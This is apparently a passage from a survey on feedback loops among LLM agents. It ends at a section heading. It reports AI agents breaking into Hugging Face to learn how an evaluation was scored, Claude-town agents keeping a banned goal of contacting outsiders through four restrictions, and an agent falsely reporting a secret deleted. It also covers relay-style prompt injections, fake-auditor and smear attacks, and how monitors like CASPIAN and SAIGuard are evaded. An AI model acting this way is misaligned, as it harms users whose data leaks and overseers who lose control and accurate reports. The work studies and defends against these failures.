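The clearest feedback loop so far occurred in a test at Microsoft, where a malicious message returned to the agent that first received it and kept circulating. In other live cases, agents that could read one another's output joined in a false accusation, acted on a forged memo and took part in an attack on another company. These cases are harder to interpret because sometimes an attacker helped the behavior spread, or every agent saw the same false notice, so feedback may not have caused the spread.

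We call a case a demonstrated loop only when records show an agent's output coming back to it and prompting more of the same behaviour. In a plausible loop, a return path exists but something else could explain the result. The remaining cases are one-way spread.

### A message that came back

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer woke each agent every few minutes, so it could act without a prompt from its user. The agents posted in a public forum, sent private messages, and traded goods. They also voted on posts and comments. These votes determined each agent's reputation score, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. The agents had weeks of conversation history by the time of the tests.

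In one attack, the red team sent a single agent a message presented as a relay game. The message contained instructions to fetch private data from the user's wallet, send the data back, and pass the instructions on to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' users.

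This is a demonstrated loop, because the attacker did nothing after the first message and the later rounds came from agents that received the instructions again from other agents. If the sixth agent had found no agents left to send the message to, the relay would have ended.

The loop kept the attack going but probably didn't amplify it. The instructions told each agent to forward the message to one other agent. If they all did exactly that, only one copy circulated at a time, which is a loop gain of about 1. The bill rose steadily, and nothing the agents did stopped the loop.

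Microsoft Research says that each agent chose its own target and that the message returned to the first agent after six hops. If each agent had picked at random from the other five, the message would have had only a 4% chance of reaching all six without a repeat, and less than a 1% chance of doing so and then returning directly to the first. So the agents may have avoided those that had already taken part, or something in the set-up may have influenced their choices.

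A loop could still form on a much larger network. In a group of 100 agents that forward a message at random, the message has an even chance of returning to an earlier recipient within about 12 hops. It probably won't return to the agent that started the relay, but returning to any earlier recipient is enough to keep it moving.

We don't know that this happened across Microsoft's whole platform. The original account gives six agents and more than 100 model calls. In a later post from the same research group, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) say that single malicious messages spread through more than 100 agents. The later figure looks like a count of calls mistaken for a count of agents, since 100 calls would leave each of 100 agents with about one call to find the data, send it and forward the message.

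### An accusation with 299 comments

The red team also started a smear campaign on the same platform. It manipulated one agent, which Microsoft Research calls Bob, into posting a false warning that another agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. It then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add supportive comments. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some of these agents invented evidence, such as a claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent's comment calling the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" got more downvotes than upvotes.

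Microsoft Research describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle in which the accusation's visibility attracted comments, the comments added made-up evidence, and votes made the accusation more visible. Bob's own behaviour fits that account. Bob wrote 108 of the comments, more than a third of the total, while the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Its warning had started a busy thread, where it saw other agents seem to confirm what it had said.

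But Bob might have commented just as much in any busy thread. A timer kept waking it, and a discussion under its own post would have been an obvious thing to respond to. We also can't tell from the number of comments whether Bob became surer that Charlie was guilty, because an agent can write 108 comments with the same confidence in each.

The attacker's help makes the size of the effect even harder to judge. Microsoft Research doesn't say how many of the 42 agents the red team had nudged, or how many comments those agents wrote. It also doesn't describe a control condition for this attack or any of the others. A useful comparison would have been the same accusation without the early votes, or with the votes hidden from the other agents.

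I think a loop is the best explanation for at least part of the pile-on, since Hashemi and colleagues found strong herding without any attacker. But we can't tell from their experiment how much of Microsoft's thread was herding, so the accusation is a plausible example of a loop rather than a confirmed one.

The platform's reputation system could have made falsehoods harder to correct over time. An agent that argues against a popular falsehood collects downvotes, and if it collects enough, it loses access to some tools. The agents best placed to correct the next falsehood would then have less power to do so. Microsoft Research doesn't report that this happened, and one unpopular comment may have made little difference to the dissenting agent's score.

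### False auditors and a helpful go-between

In another attack, the red team registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted a victim about the same non-existent audit and said the other two could confirm it. A victim that checked the story with either of them was therefore still asking the red team.

Many agents complied, although Microsoft Research doesn't give a number. One replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with and a summary of each conversation. It had heard from all three accounts within eight seconds, a possible sign that they were not auditors working separately. Another agent reported that it had already completed the verification, which the system's logs contradicted.

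The false agreement here came from accounts the attacker controlled. No honest agent received its own output back as support, so the spread was one-way. As with the copied reports in the notes file, the victim mistakes one source for several, but here the attacker has to write each confirmation.

One victim ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. The agent would then read that text every time it acted, so the compromise could last long after the three accounts became inactive. This would become a feedback loop if the agent's later actions led it to add more instructions of the same kind.

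The red team's last attack used an honest agent as a go-between. The attacker told Charlie that it was Bob's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about Bob's set-up. Charlie expanded this short instruction into its own friendly questions. Over five messages, Bob revealed a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a pharmacy and an emergency contact, and Charlie passed them to the attacker.

Charlie, the go-between, made the request more persuasive than the original, so it may have amplified the attack. Any amplification happened in a single pass, and as far as we can tell, nothing Bob wrote made Charlie more committed to the false role. A tester could send Bob the same friendly questions directly and see whether it answers, so Microsoft Research's claim that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of these attacks seems too strong in this case.

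### Agents that learned to refuse

Some agents on Microsoft's platform resisted. One agent contacted by the false auditors replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Another began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general request to protect its user's private data.

In one case, attacks prompted a forum discussion that one agent turned into a manifesto about privacy. The manifesto became one of the most popular posts, and other agents later used its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research says new agents picked up these privacy norms before encountering any of the attacks.

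This looks like negative feedback on the attacks, because an attack prompted a discussion that made the next one less likely to succeed. It relied on much the same features as the pile-on, since agents read popular posts and repeated what they found there. Those features helped spread a warning here and a lie in the pile-on, and agents can't tell from a post's votes which of the two they are reading.

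The shared wording is good evidence that the manifesto influenced how agents refused, but weaker evidence that it made them refuse, because an agent that would have refused anyway might still borrow a well-known phrase. Microsoft Research doesn't report refusal rates from before and after the post, and it stresses that only a small number of agents developed these habits.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

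In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) put six agents in a live laboratory environment for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. The agents had email accounts, files and lasting memory, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) shared a Discord server and ran on Kimi K2.5. The other two, Doug and Mira, shared a second server and ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

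One exchange between agents ran for at least nine days, which was most of the study. The paper calls this looping and classifies it as wasted resources, which was the harm in this case. The exchange demonstrates a loop of activity, because each reply gave the other agent something new to answer. Its length doesn't show that a compromise grew, since agents can keep replying to each other without becoming more dangerous.

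The paper also reports agents that reinforced each other's poor security judgement. This is plausibly a feedback loop, but the agents on each server all ran on the same model, so they may have made the same mistake independently. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to ask each agent for its judgement before it heard from the other.

Agents also helped each other resist. Doug and Mira did most of the tasks a stranger gave them, including listing files and running commands, but they refused to hand over their configuration files. Shapira and colleagues present this as agents coordinating over suspicious requests. On the project's website, Shapira (2026) counts six safety behaviours alongside ten vulnerabilities. A shared model could strengthen resistance as well as weaken it, since two copies may also share a correct suspicion.

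#### An arrest for something that never happened

In one episode of the study, a false report got out of the laboratory. A researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion, and with the researcher's approval, it wiped its own email set-up. It then announced that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

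The next day, Ash's owner asked it to write about what had happened, and it published its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The day after that, people outside the laboratory told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting confidential information without permission.

The other agent had probably read Ash's post, though the paper doesn't prove it. If so, one agent's false belief became another agent's public accusation, which made the claim worse by calling the supposed deletion theft. The paper doesn't report that the accusation changed what Ash did next, so this was one-way spread in a network that nobody was experimenting on.

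#### Why loops may have had little chance to grow

Most of the agents' actions started with a human request. The software was supposed to wake each agent every 30 minutes and run scheduled tasks, but both features were unreliable. Even after an update fixed some of the faults, the agents rarely acted on their own. At Microsoft, by comparison, a timer woke the agents every few minutes. A loop has fewer chances to repeat when agents seldom wake up, so its absence in a two-week study is weak evidence of what would happen with a working timer.

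The agents did have a return path through their own files. Each could edit its memory and even its operating instructions, and the software showed those instructions to the model on every turn. If an attacker persuades an agent to change its instructions once, the agent reads the change as an instruction on every later turn. This loop requires only one agent, so cutting contact between agents wouldn't break it.

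Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. Many of the failures they describe involved no other agent. For example, Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after the stranger claimed to be in a hurry. In a group of agents, failures like this one can provide the initial compromise, but they don't show whether feedback between the agents would amplify it.

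### Eight simulated towns

Emergence AI, an American company, tested what happens when an attack is over but the agents still remember it. It built eight virtual towns with ten agents in each. The agents earned a digital currency, created tools, and could change their town's constitution if 70% of the surviving agents agreed. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, seven towns each used a single model, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, while the eighth mixed several. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The town that ran on Grok 4.3 died out on its fourth day, when all its agents ran out of energy.

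#### The address in memory

From the fourth day to the seventh, the researchers sent the agents three waves of malicious messages. The first used a link from an unknown sender, the second used a similar message that seemed to come from another resident, and the third contained the malicious instructions in its text. Agents in all seven remaining towns recognised the danger and warned the others.

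Some of the agents kept interacting with the material anyway. In several cases, agents saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that a check straight after the attack could have made the problem seem solved.

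The memory kept the link but lost the reason for caution, as the writing agent did with the audit claim in the briefing example. The agent's own note then came back as input and prompted the same risky action, so there was a return path. I'd call this a plausible loop, because one more visit in 46 hours shows that the compromise survived but not that it grew. To show growth, we'd need more frequent visits or more agents making them.

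The warnings may also have spread the address, if an agent quoted it to neighbours that didn't already have it. It is unclear from either account whether this happened.

#### The forged memo

On the tenth day, every agent saw a forged memo from the town's administrator. It said that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. Inc. Russia reports that no town's agents checked the story before they began to act on it.

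| Town | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Gemini | Passed an act to preserve their legacy within 78 minutes, then several constitutional amendments over the next five days, one of which abolished the central bank |
| DeepSeek | Published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false story kept circulating |
| Claude | Published a correction after two days, by which time they had built other ideas around the threat |

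All the agents saw the memo at the same moment, so the whole town could believe it without anyone passing it on. The early reaction was therefore like a group of trading programs selling on the same signal. Feedback is more likely to have contributed to what came later. In the DeepSeek town, for instance, the story persisted after a public correction, perhaps because agents kept seeing it in one another's posts, or just because they remembered the memo.

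We can't tell from these towns which models resist false stories best, because each model had only one town. Hashemi and colleagues found that parallel groups of agents on the same model could diverge widely, so another Gemini town might have behaved differently. *Emergence World* (2026), an earlier study with a similar design, ran five towns for 15 days. Every town had the same rules, roles and starting conditions, and only the models differed. The paper says its purpose wasn't to rank the models.

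Techno-Science reports that none of the eight towns withstood all three of the study's attacks, the last of which exposed agents' private memories to other agents. The Grok town died out before it had undergone all three, so the result applies to only seven towns.

#### A goal that survived four bans

The agents in the Claude town also developed a goal that nobody had planted. While studying their town's economy, they decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. Inc. Russia says the agents kept this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions.

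When the researchers finally closed off contact, the agents agreed on a "vow of silence", and messages between them fell by about 81%. Both the goal and the silence look like norms that the agents maintained together. An agent that had dropped the goal could have picked it up again from the other nine, the kind of return that matters in the contagion model. Alternatively, each agent may have kept the goal in its own memory. The case is another plausible feedback loop, though it involved no attacker or planted seed.

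### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

This case is relevant because a harmful course of action spread, or seemed to spread, through a very large group of agents that could read one another's messages. Unlike a false audit or a malicious relay, it didn't start with a small compromise introduced by an outside attacker.

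The numbers alone don't show that the messages caused agents to join. The agents were in the same evaluation, and METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. Each agent could have had that motive on its own, so many of the 700 might have attempted something similar without the messages.

The messages could also have helped agents join the attack without persuading them. An agent already inclined to take part may have needed only information that another agent had found. Communication would then have made the attack larger, but the influence could have run in only one direction, from the agents that found the information to those that used it.

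The Cooperative AI Foundation's example of an agent that cited its peers is some evidence of reinforcement, since each agent that continues gives the others another example to cite. But it's only one agent, and it was explaining why it continued, not why it joined. A model's stated reason also may not be what changed its behaviour.

The messages would be a more likely cause if agents usually joined the attack soon after reading about it, and similar agents that hadn't read about it stayed out. Even then, the agents most inclined to attack might also have been the most likely to read the messages. A stronger test would be to rerun the evaluation in a safe copy, with some agents unable to see what the others had done. The 500 or so agents that didn't join are as important as the 700 that did, because comparing the two groups could show whether reading the same messages had much effect on its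 own.

Until someone makes such a comparison, the incident is a plausible but unconfirmed feedback loop. It's much larger than Microsoft's relay, but the relay is better evidence of feedback because the researchers knew what the seed was and saw it return.

### How the cases compare

Most of these cases come from people who were trying to make agents fail and who chose which failures to describe, so we can't use them to estimate how common loops are in ordinary use. The last column of the table gives the comparison that would most reduce the remaining doubt about each possible loop.

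| Case | Classification | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's relay game | Demonstrated loop | The same message on a larger network, to see whether it still returns |
| Microsoft's false accusation | Plausible loop | The same post with votes and comments hidden |
| Microsoft's false auditors | One-way spread | – |
| Microsoft's onboarding buddy | One-way spread | – |
| Microsoft's privacy manifesto | Plausible loop that reduced harm | The same attacks on agents that hadn't read it |
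| Nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos* | Demonstrated loop of activity, with no compromise shown to grow | Risky actions at the start and end of the exchange |
| Shared poor judgement in *Agents of Chaos* | Plausible loop | Each agent's judgement before it hears from the other |
| Ash's "arrest" | One-way spread | – |
| Stored address in the simulated towns | Plausible loop | The same agent with the entry removed from its memory |
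| Forged memo in the simulated towns | Plausible loop after a shared signal | The same memo with agents unable to read one another's posts about it |
| Contact with people outside the Claude town | Plausible loop, no planted seed | Agents with the goal removed from their own memories but not from their neighbours' |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Plausible loop, no planted seed | The same evaluation with messages withheld from some agents |

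## How can amplification be detected?

Checking agents one at a time can miss amplification because each agent may be behaving normally. In the briefing example, a monitor could find nothing wrong with any single step, even though the steps together lead the agents to treat the vendor's claim as established fact. A detector therefore has to track influence across agents and over time without flagging ordinary teamwork.

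### Small deviations with a large combined effect

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, report a pilot in which six agents did the same task normally and after an attack on one agent's tools. They represented each agent's state as a vector, s, and measured how far the attack moved it:

D = ‖s_attacked − s_normal‖ / ‖s_normal‖ × 100%

No agent deviated by more than 3.00%, but the combined state of all six deviated by 51.78%, more than 17 times as much.

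This ratio depends on how the researchers combined the six states, which the paper doesn't specify. If they joined the vectors end to end, the combined deviation couldn't exceed 3%. Averaging the vectors can give a larger figure, but only if they partly cancel out. For six equally long vectors at right angles to one another, the limit is about 7%. To reach 51.78%, the average vector would have to be less than 6% as long as a typical agent's vector, and the percentage would then be large mainly because its denominator was small. The pilot therefore doesn't show that the attack's effect grew 17-fold.

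The evidence that local checks miss attacks is better. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge and varied how much of the conversation it was given. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs, the judge detected 41.2% of attacks in the AutoGen framework when given one turn at a time and 61.2% when given a ten-turn window. Given the whole run, it detected 71.3%, but the run had then finished and it was too late to intervene.

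Small changes can also flip a decision. Suppose five agents score a supplier's risk from 0 to 100, and the company rejects any supplier that averages 50 or more. If the correct average is 51 and a loop lowers every score by two points, the company approves a supplier it should have rejected. A two-point change in one agent's score would look like normal variation.

### Signs in the logs

HARP measures harm amplification by comparing an attacked run with a clean one. A live detector has only the current run, so it has to look for signs of amplification in the logs.

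The most direct sign of feedback is a claim that returns to the agent that first wrote it. We can find these returns by giving each claim an identifier, logging every read and write with a timestamp, and searching forward from an agent's output for a path to its later input. A claim can return without amplification, so we also need to compare the agent's behaviour before and after the claim returns. For instance, if each rise in the agent's stated confidence is half the previous one, the loop gain is about 0.5.

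Detecting amplification requires tracking a claim through rewording, which the lineage-graph layer described in the next section is meant to do. Test data for this is scarce. Of the 20 evaluations that Yang and colleagues classified as using full execution traces, only one reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. They also point out that such a graph doesn't prove causation, so a tester still has to remove a link and rerun the task to test for it.

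Another sign is a large number of endorsements that trace back to very few origins. If q_o is the share of endorsements that trace to origin o, the effective number of origins is

1 / Σ q_o²

If nine of the audit's ten endorsements trace to the vendor's page and one to another source, the claim has only about 1.2 effective origins.

Adoption that rises by a steady factor each round (the growth factor in the contagion model) is a sign of contagion. The raw factor falls as fewer agents are left to persuade. This can be corrected by dividing the number of new adopters by the product of the number of current adopters and the share of agents that haven't adopted the claim. For example, if the number of adopters in a group of 20 goes from 2 to 4, 7, 12 and 17, the raw factor falls from 2 to 1.4, but the corrected rate stays between 0.9 and 1.1. The count should include only agents that rely on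 the claim.

Agents may also exchange many messages without making progress. A monitor can count the messages since the last verified result, such as a passed test or a newly found document, and raise an alarm if the count is higher than in almost all clean runs. This would probably have caught Microsoft's relay game, but it would miss the false audit because the briefing team keeps delivering briefings on time.

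### Following influence with CASPIAN

CASPIAN, which Venkatesh and colleagues published in May 2026, estimates how strongly each agent influences every other agent on each turn. It monitors messages, shared memory, tool use, and execution data such as errors and delays. For each pair of agents, it predicts the receiver's behaviour from the receiver's own history, then measures how well the sender's activity explains what the prediction missed. The paper calls this causal influence, but the method tests whether one agent's activity helps predict another's, so two agents that react to the same unseen event could appear to influence each other.

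CASPIAN puts these estimates in a matrix and computes its two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two strongest patterns of influence. It goes on alert when three things happen on the same turn:

- λ₁ + λ₂ rises, so there is more influence overall.
- The gap, 1 − λ₂/λ₁, shrinks, so the second pattern is catching up with the first.
- λ₁ itself rises.

For example, if λ₁ goes from 1.0 to 1.2 and λ₂ from 0.2 to 0.6, the total rises by 50% and the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5. CASPIAN treats a shrinking gap as a sign that influence is starting to persist instead of fading.

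It confirms an attack immediately if there is a path between agents with no weak link and either the ratio λ₂/λ₁ has changed abruptly or influence has spread across several channels. Otherwise it watches for 1/gap turns, rounded up (two turns in the example). It then confirms the attack if the alert held for at least half of those turns and at least one abrupt change or spread across channels occurred.

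Two of CASPIAN's printed formulas don't seem to work as described. Before computing the singular values, CASPIAN divides each influence by the square root of the product of the sender's outgoing strength and the receiver's incoming strength. If these strengths are simple totals, λ₁ is almost exactly 1 whatever the agents do, so it can't signal growth. The test for an abrupt change passes if the relative change in λ₂/λ₁ is larger than the absolute change. For a ratio below 1, this is true whenever the gap shrinks, so the test passes almost automatically. But a version of CASPIAN that used only λ₁ still detected 61.0% of attacks, so the code probably differs from the formulas.

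CASPIAN also can't distinguish a loop from a one-way cascade using singular values alone. A one-way chain has a spectral radius of 0, but its singular values can be as large as a loop's. The tests measured whether CASPIAN could detect attacks, but didn't compare the same attack with and without a return path.

#### How well did it work?

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones from two benchmarks, including Kavathekar and colleagues' TAMAS. They ran each scenario in four frameworks, for 2,908 runs in total. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean runs, CASPIAN detected 79.0% of attacks. It detected 61.2% when it monitored only messages and 75.3% when it also monitored memory and tools. Much of the evidence was therefore outside the conversation.

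CASPIAN raised an alert within five turns of the attack in 74.3% of cases. These early alerts come from the fixed rules above, and the paper doesn't report how often those rules flag a clean run. The 5% false-alarm rate doesn't apply to them because it goes with the 79.0% figure, which is based on the strongest evidence from the whole run and an adjustable threshold.

Once an attack began to spread, CASPIAN took an average of 1.5 to 2.7 turns to confirm it and trace its path, depending on the benchmark and framework. In 73–86% of cases, it correctly identified the agent where the attack started. It identified that agent, the main amplifier and the main relay all correctly in only 33–51% of cases. The monitoring itself added less than 1% to the time per turn.

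### Looking for unusual agents

An earlier approach, *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), looks for agents under attack using a graph that links agents that communicate. It converts each agent's messages into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). A graph neural network combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents it receives messages from, and estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. The researchers trained the network on conversations with known attackers. After each round, G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of any agent it flags.

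In tests with poisoned memory, G-Safeguard recognised attackers with mostly above 75% accuracy, even in groups running on models it hadn't seen in training. Accuracy can be misleading, though. If three out of eight agents are attackers, a detector that never flags any agent is still right about 62.5% of the agents. It is more informative that G-Safeguard still helped in groups much larger than the eight-agent ones it was trained on. In a group of 65 agents, 11.5% were giving wrong or malicious output after three rounds with G-Safeguard, compared with 50.8% without it.

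G-Safeguard can flag an agent only after the agent has written something, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has already compromised some agents by then. Venkatesh and colleagues measured G-Safeguard's speed when they compared CASPIAN with other detectors. The table gives their results for AutoGen.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms | Attacks detected within five turns |
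|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Single messages | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| G-Safeguard | The conversation graph, after training on labelled attacks | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| GUARDIAN | How the conversation graph changes over time | 63.2% | 49.8% |
| BlindGuard | The conversation graph, without labelled attacks | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | Influence through four channels | 86.8% | 79.2% |

This comparison comes from CASPIAN's own paper, and its results for another framework, LLM Debate, are inconsistent. In the comparison, CASPIAN detected 84.2% of attacks in LLM Debate, but in the paper's breakdown by attack type, no figure for that framework is above 76.1%. CASPIAN's lead may be real, but another group needs to confirm it.

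G-Safeguard has some outside support. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapted it to agents that recommend products and found that it reduced the contamination of user agents in every case, while BlindGuard had a moderate effect in most cases.

Newer detectors focus more on how an attack spreads. *PropGuard* (2026) traces harmful influence back to its source. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes INFA-GUARD, which distinguishes attackers from the honest agents they have infected. This distinction is particularly useful in a loop. The research agent may repeat the false audit claim more often than any other agent, but it is honest and best placed to discover that no audit report exists.

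### Simulating a message before delivery

SAIGuard tries to predict a message's effect before any agent reads it. It converts each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a vector and attaches the new message to its recipient. A graph neural network then estimates how the message would affect the other agents, with each layer representing one round of communication. SAIGuard also combines the agents' predicted states into one state for the whole system.

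To decide whether the result is suspicious, SAIGuard uses a second network that has learned to reconstruct these states from clean runs only. A state unlike anything in those runs should be harder to reconstruct. The threshold for the reconstruction error is

median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a clean run's error from the median. If the median error is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, the threshold is about 0.19. SAIGuard stops the message if the error for any agent or for the whole system exceeds its threshold.

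Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard mainly on groups of eight agents, with three attacks per group. On a dataset of poisoned memories, it caught 99.01% of malicious messages, and 98.36% of the messages it flagged were malicious. They don't report a false-alarm rate, but if three in eight messages were malicious, these figures imply about 1%. Across four kinds of attack, SAIGuard reduced the average success rate from 34.6% to 5.4%, compared with 17.4% for G-Safeguard. SAIGuard acts before a message arrives, so there is no detection delay in the usual sense, but Shi and colleagues don't report how long each check takes.

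The simulation seems to matter less than the pilot suggests. Without it, SAIGuard still caught 96.68% of malicious messages on the same dataset, and 95.24% of the messages it flagged were malicious, so most malicious messages could be recognised without predicting how they would spread. The simulation also has only two layers, so it covers only two steps of spread. The false audit takes three steps to return to the research agent, passing through the writing and reviewing agents, so the simulation would end one step before the loop closed.

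### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is under attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacked runs but also flags 2% of clean ones. In 100,000 runs, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and raises 1,998 false alarms, so only about 4.5% of its alarms are correct.

Benchmarks contain so many attacks that they understate the share of a detector's alarms that would be false in ordinary use. About 77% of the runs in CASPIAN's tests were attacks, so with a 79.0% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, about 98% of its alarms would be correct. If 1 run in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1.6% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

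False alarms also add up when a detector checks each message separately. Eight agents that each write four messages give it 32 chances to raise a false alarm. If SAIGuard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and these errors were independent, about 27% of clean runs would contain at least one false alarm.

In the first example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. Current tests are too small to verify a rate that low. CASPIAN's tests included 676 clean runs, and even if none had produced a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.4%.

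A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and checked only the runs that the first had flagged, about 69% of the runs flagged by both would be attacks, and the pair would still catch 90% of attacks. But if the second detector relied on the same embeddings, it might repeat many of the first one's false alarms. Looking for the original audit report would be a better second check, because it uses evidence from outside the conversation.

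### Useful agreement and false consensus

Agents are supposed to agree when the evidence is good. If one agent finds a bug and the others confirm it, the finding may spread as quickly as a planted falsehood would. A correction can also spread this way, as the privacy manifesto on Microsoft's platform did, and a detector that suppressed corrections would help the attacker.

As Yang and colleagues note, agreement alone doesn't establish independent support, so counting the origins of a claim is more useful than counting the agents that endorse it. But the number of origins doesn't show whether the claim is true, because a single genuine audit report may be all the evidence it needs, while several websites may have copied the same mistake.

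A better test is for a monitor to show a fresh agent the evidence without the other agents' endorsements and ask for its judgement. If the fresh agent doubts the claim but becomes confident when it sees the endorsements, the agents are probably relying on each other's agreement rather than on the evidence. This test works less well if the fresh agent runs on the same model as the others and makes the same mistake from the same source, so someone still has to check the claim against independent evidence.

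The harmless runs used to test detectors should therefore include true but surprising claims that spread quickly. CASPIAN's tests may have had few of these, since 69 of their 169 harmless scenarios were ordinary maths and coding tasks. Venkatesh and colleagues found that the gap between λ₁ and λ₂ stayed wide during normal collaboration, but sudden, justified agreement would be a harder test.

### Attackers that adapt

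Most of these results come from attacks that weren't designed to avoid the detector. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, found that attackers who know how embedding-based detectors work can evade them, including detectors like G-Safeguard. They also found that the signs of an attack fade as honest agents repeat the attacker's content, especially in densely connected groups. An amplified claim can therefore become harder to detect as it spreads.

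CASPIAN doesn't rely only on message content, which may make it harder to fool, but Venkatesh and colleagues leave attackers who try to evade it to future work. Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard on established kinds of attack and don't report any designed to evade it. Both sets of results are more relevant to attackers who don't know about the detector, and perhaps to honest mistakes, which no one is trying to hide.

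A fair test of a detector would let the attacker study it and try repeatedly to evade it. Researchers would set the false-alarm rate beforehand, using clean runs the attacker couldn't influence, and count how many agents had adopted the attacker's claim before the first alarm.

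## What breaks the loop, and at what cost?

Detecting a false claim does little good unless something then stops it from spreading. When Xie and colleagues left their defence's checks running but removed its ability to hold messages back, the final product escaped infection in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

In the contagion model, a defence can lower the chance that an agent adopts a claim (β), raise the rate at which agents drop it (δ), or change who reads whom (A). In the six-agent mesh used earlier, where β was 0.37, raising δ alone can't prevent growth. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round, each adoption would lead to 1.85 new ones. Lowering β alone would work only if β fell below 0.005. But combining moderate changes can work. If β halves, each agent reads two others instead of five, and each has a 40% chance of dropping the claim each round, the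 claim dies out.

### Checking each claim against its history

Xie and colleagues' defence keeps a lineage graph, a record of where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. The software sits between the agents and handles every message in four steps:

1. It splits the message into separate claims and compares each with the claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones can pass, claims that contradict them have to go back, and the rest are uncertain.
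2. A policy decides what to do with the uncertain claims. "Speed" passes them on with a warning tag and "Strict" verifies them all. "Balanced" verifies only those from influential agents, such as the ones that summarise or decide.
3. To verify a claim, the software looks for outside evidence and asks a language model to judge it. The claim may still be uncertain afterwards, in which case it keeps its tag.
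4. If the message contains a contradicted claim, the software returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it deletes the contradicted claims and sends the rest.

This defence stops repetition from turning an uncertain claim into an established one. When the writing agent drops "according to the vendor's page", the software tags the audit claim again, because it still doesn't follow from anything confirmed. The research agent then gets its claim back with a warning instead of an approval.

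A mistake in the third step would have the opposite effect. If the verifier accepted the vendor's page as outside evidence, it would confirm the false claim that an audit took place. The software would then let through every restatement of that claim and send back any report that there was no audit. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in memory stores that admitted only records consistent with existing ones.

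Xie and colleagues tested the defence on agents arranged in a chain, a mesh and a star, using both bare claims and claims presented as company policy or a security warning. They compared it with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own output before sending it; AGrail, which checks whole messages; and a control-flow guard, which blocks any handover between agents that breaks set rules. The fourth column averages the paper's results for only the claims presented as policy or a warning.

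| Defence | Final product not infected | Usable and not infected | Usable and not infected, persuasive framings only | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 6% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 1% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 2% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Lineage graph, Speed | 89% | 88% | 84% | 21,227 | 150 |
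| Lineage graph, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 89% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, Strict | 94% | 93% | 91% | 57,610 | 218 |

The paper's main result is that the defence prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average for Speed, and it includes bare claims, which usually fail anyway. The lowest single result was 58.3%, for Speed in the star when the claim appealed to authority. AGrail and the control-flow guard also prevented many infections, but mostly in runs that left the team without a usable product.

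Undefended runs in a related test averaged 7,365 tokens and 41 seconds. If those runs are comparable, Speed roughly triples the number of tokens and Strict increases it almost eightfold. The overhead figures in the table cover only successful runs, so they make defences that often fail look better than they are.

These results all come from attacked runs, so they don't show how often the defence would disrupt a clean one. They also don't show that the defence breaks feedback loops in particular. It worked in the chain, which has no return path, so at least some of the benefit comes from stopping one-way spread.

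### Comparing an agent's answer with its evidence

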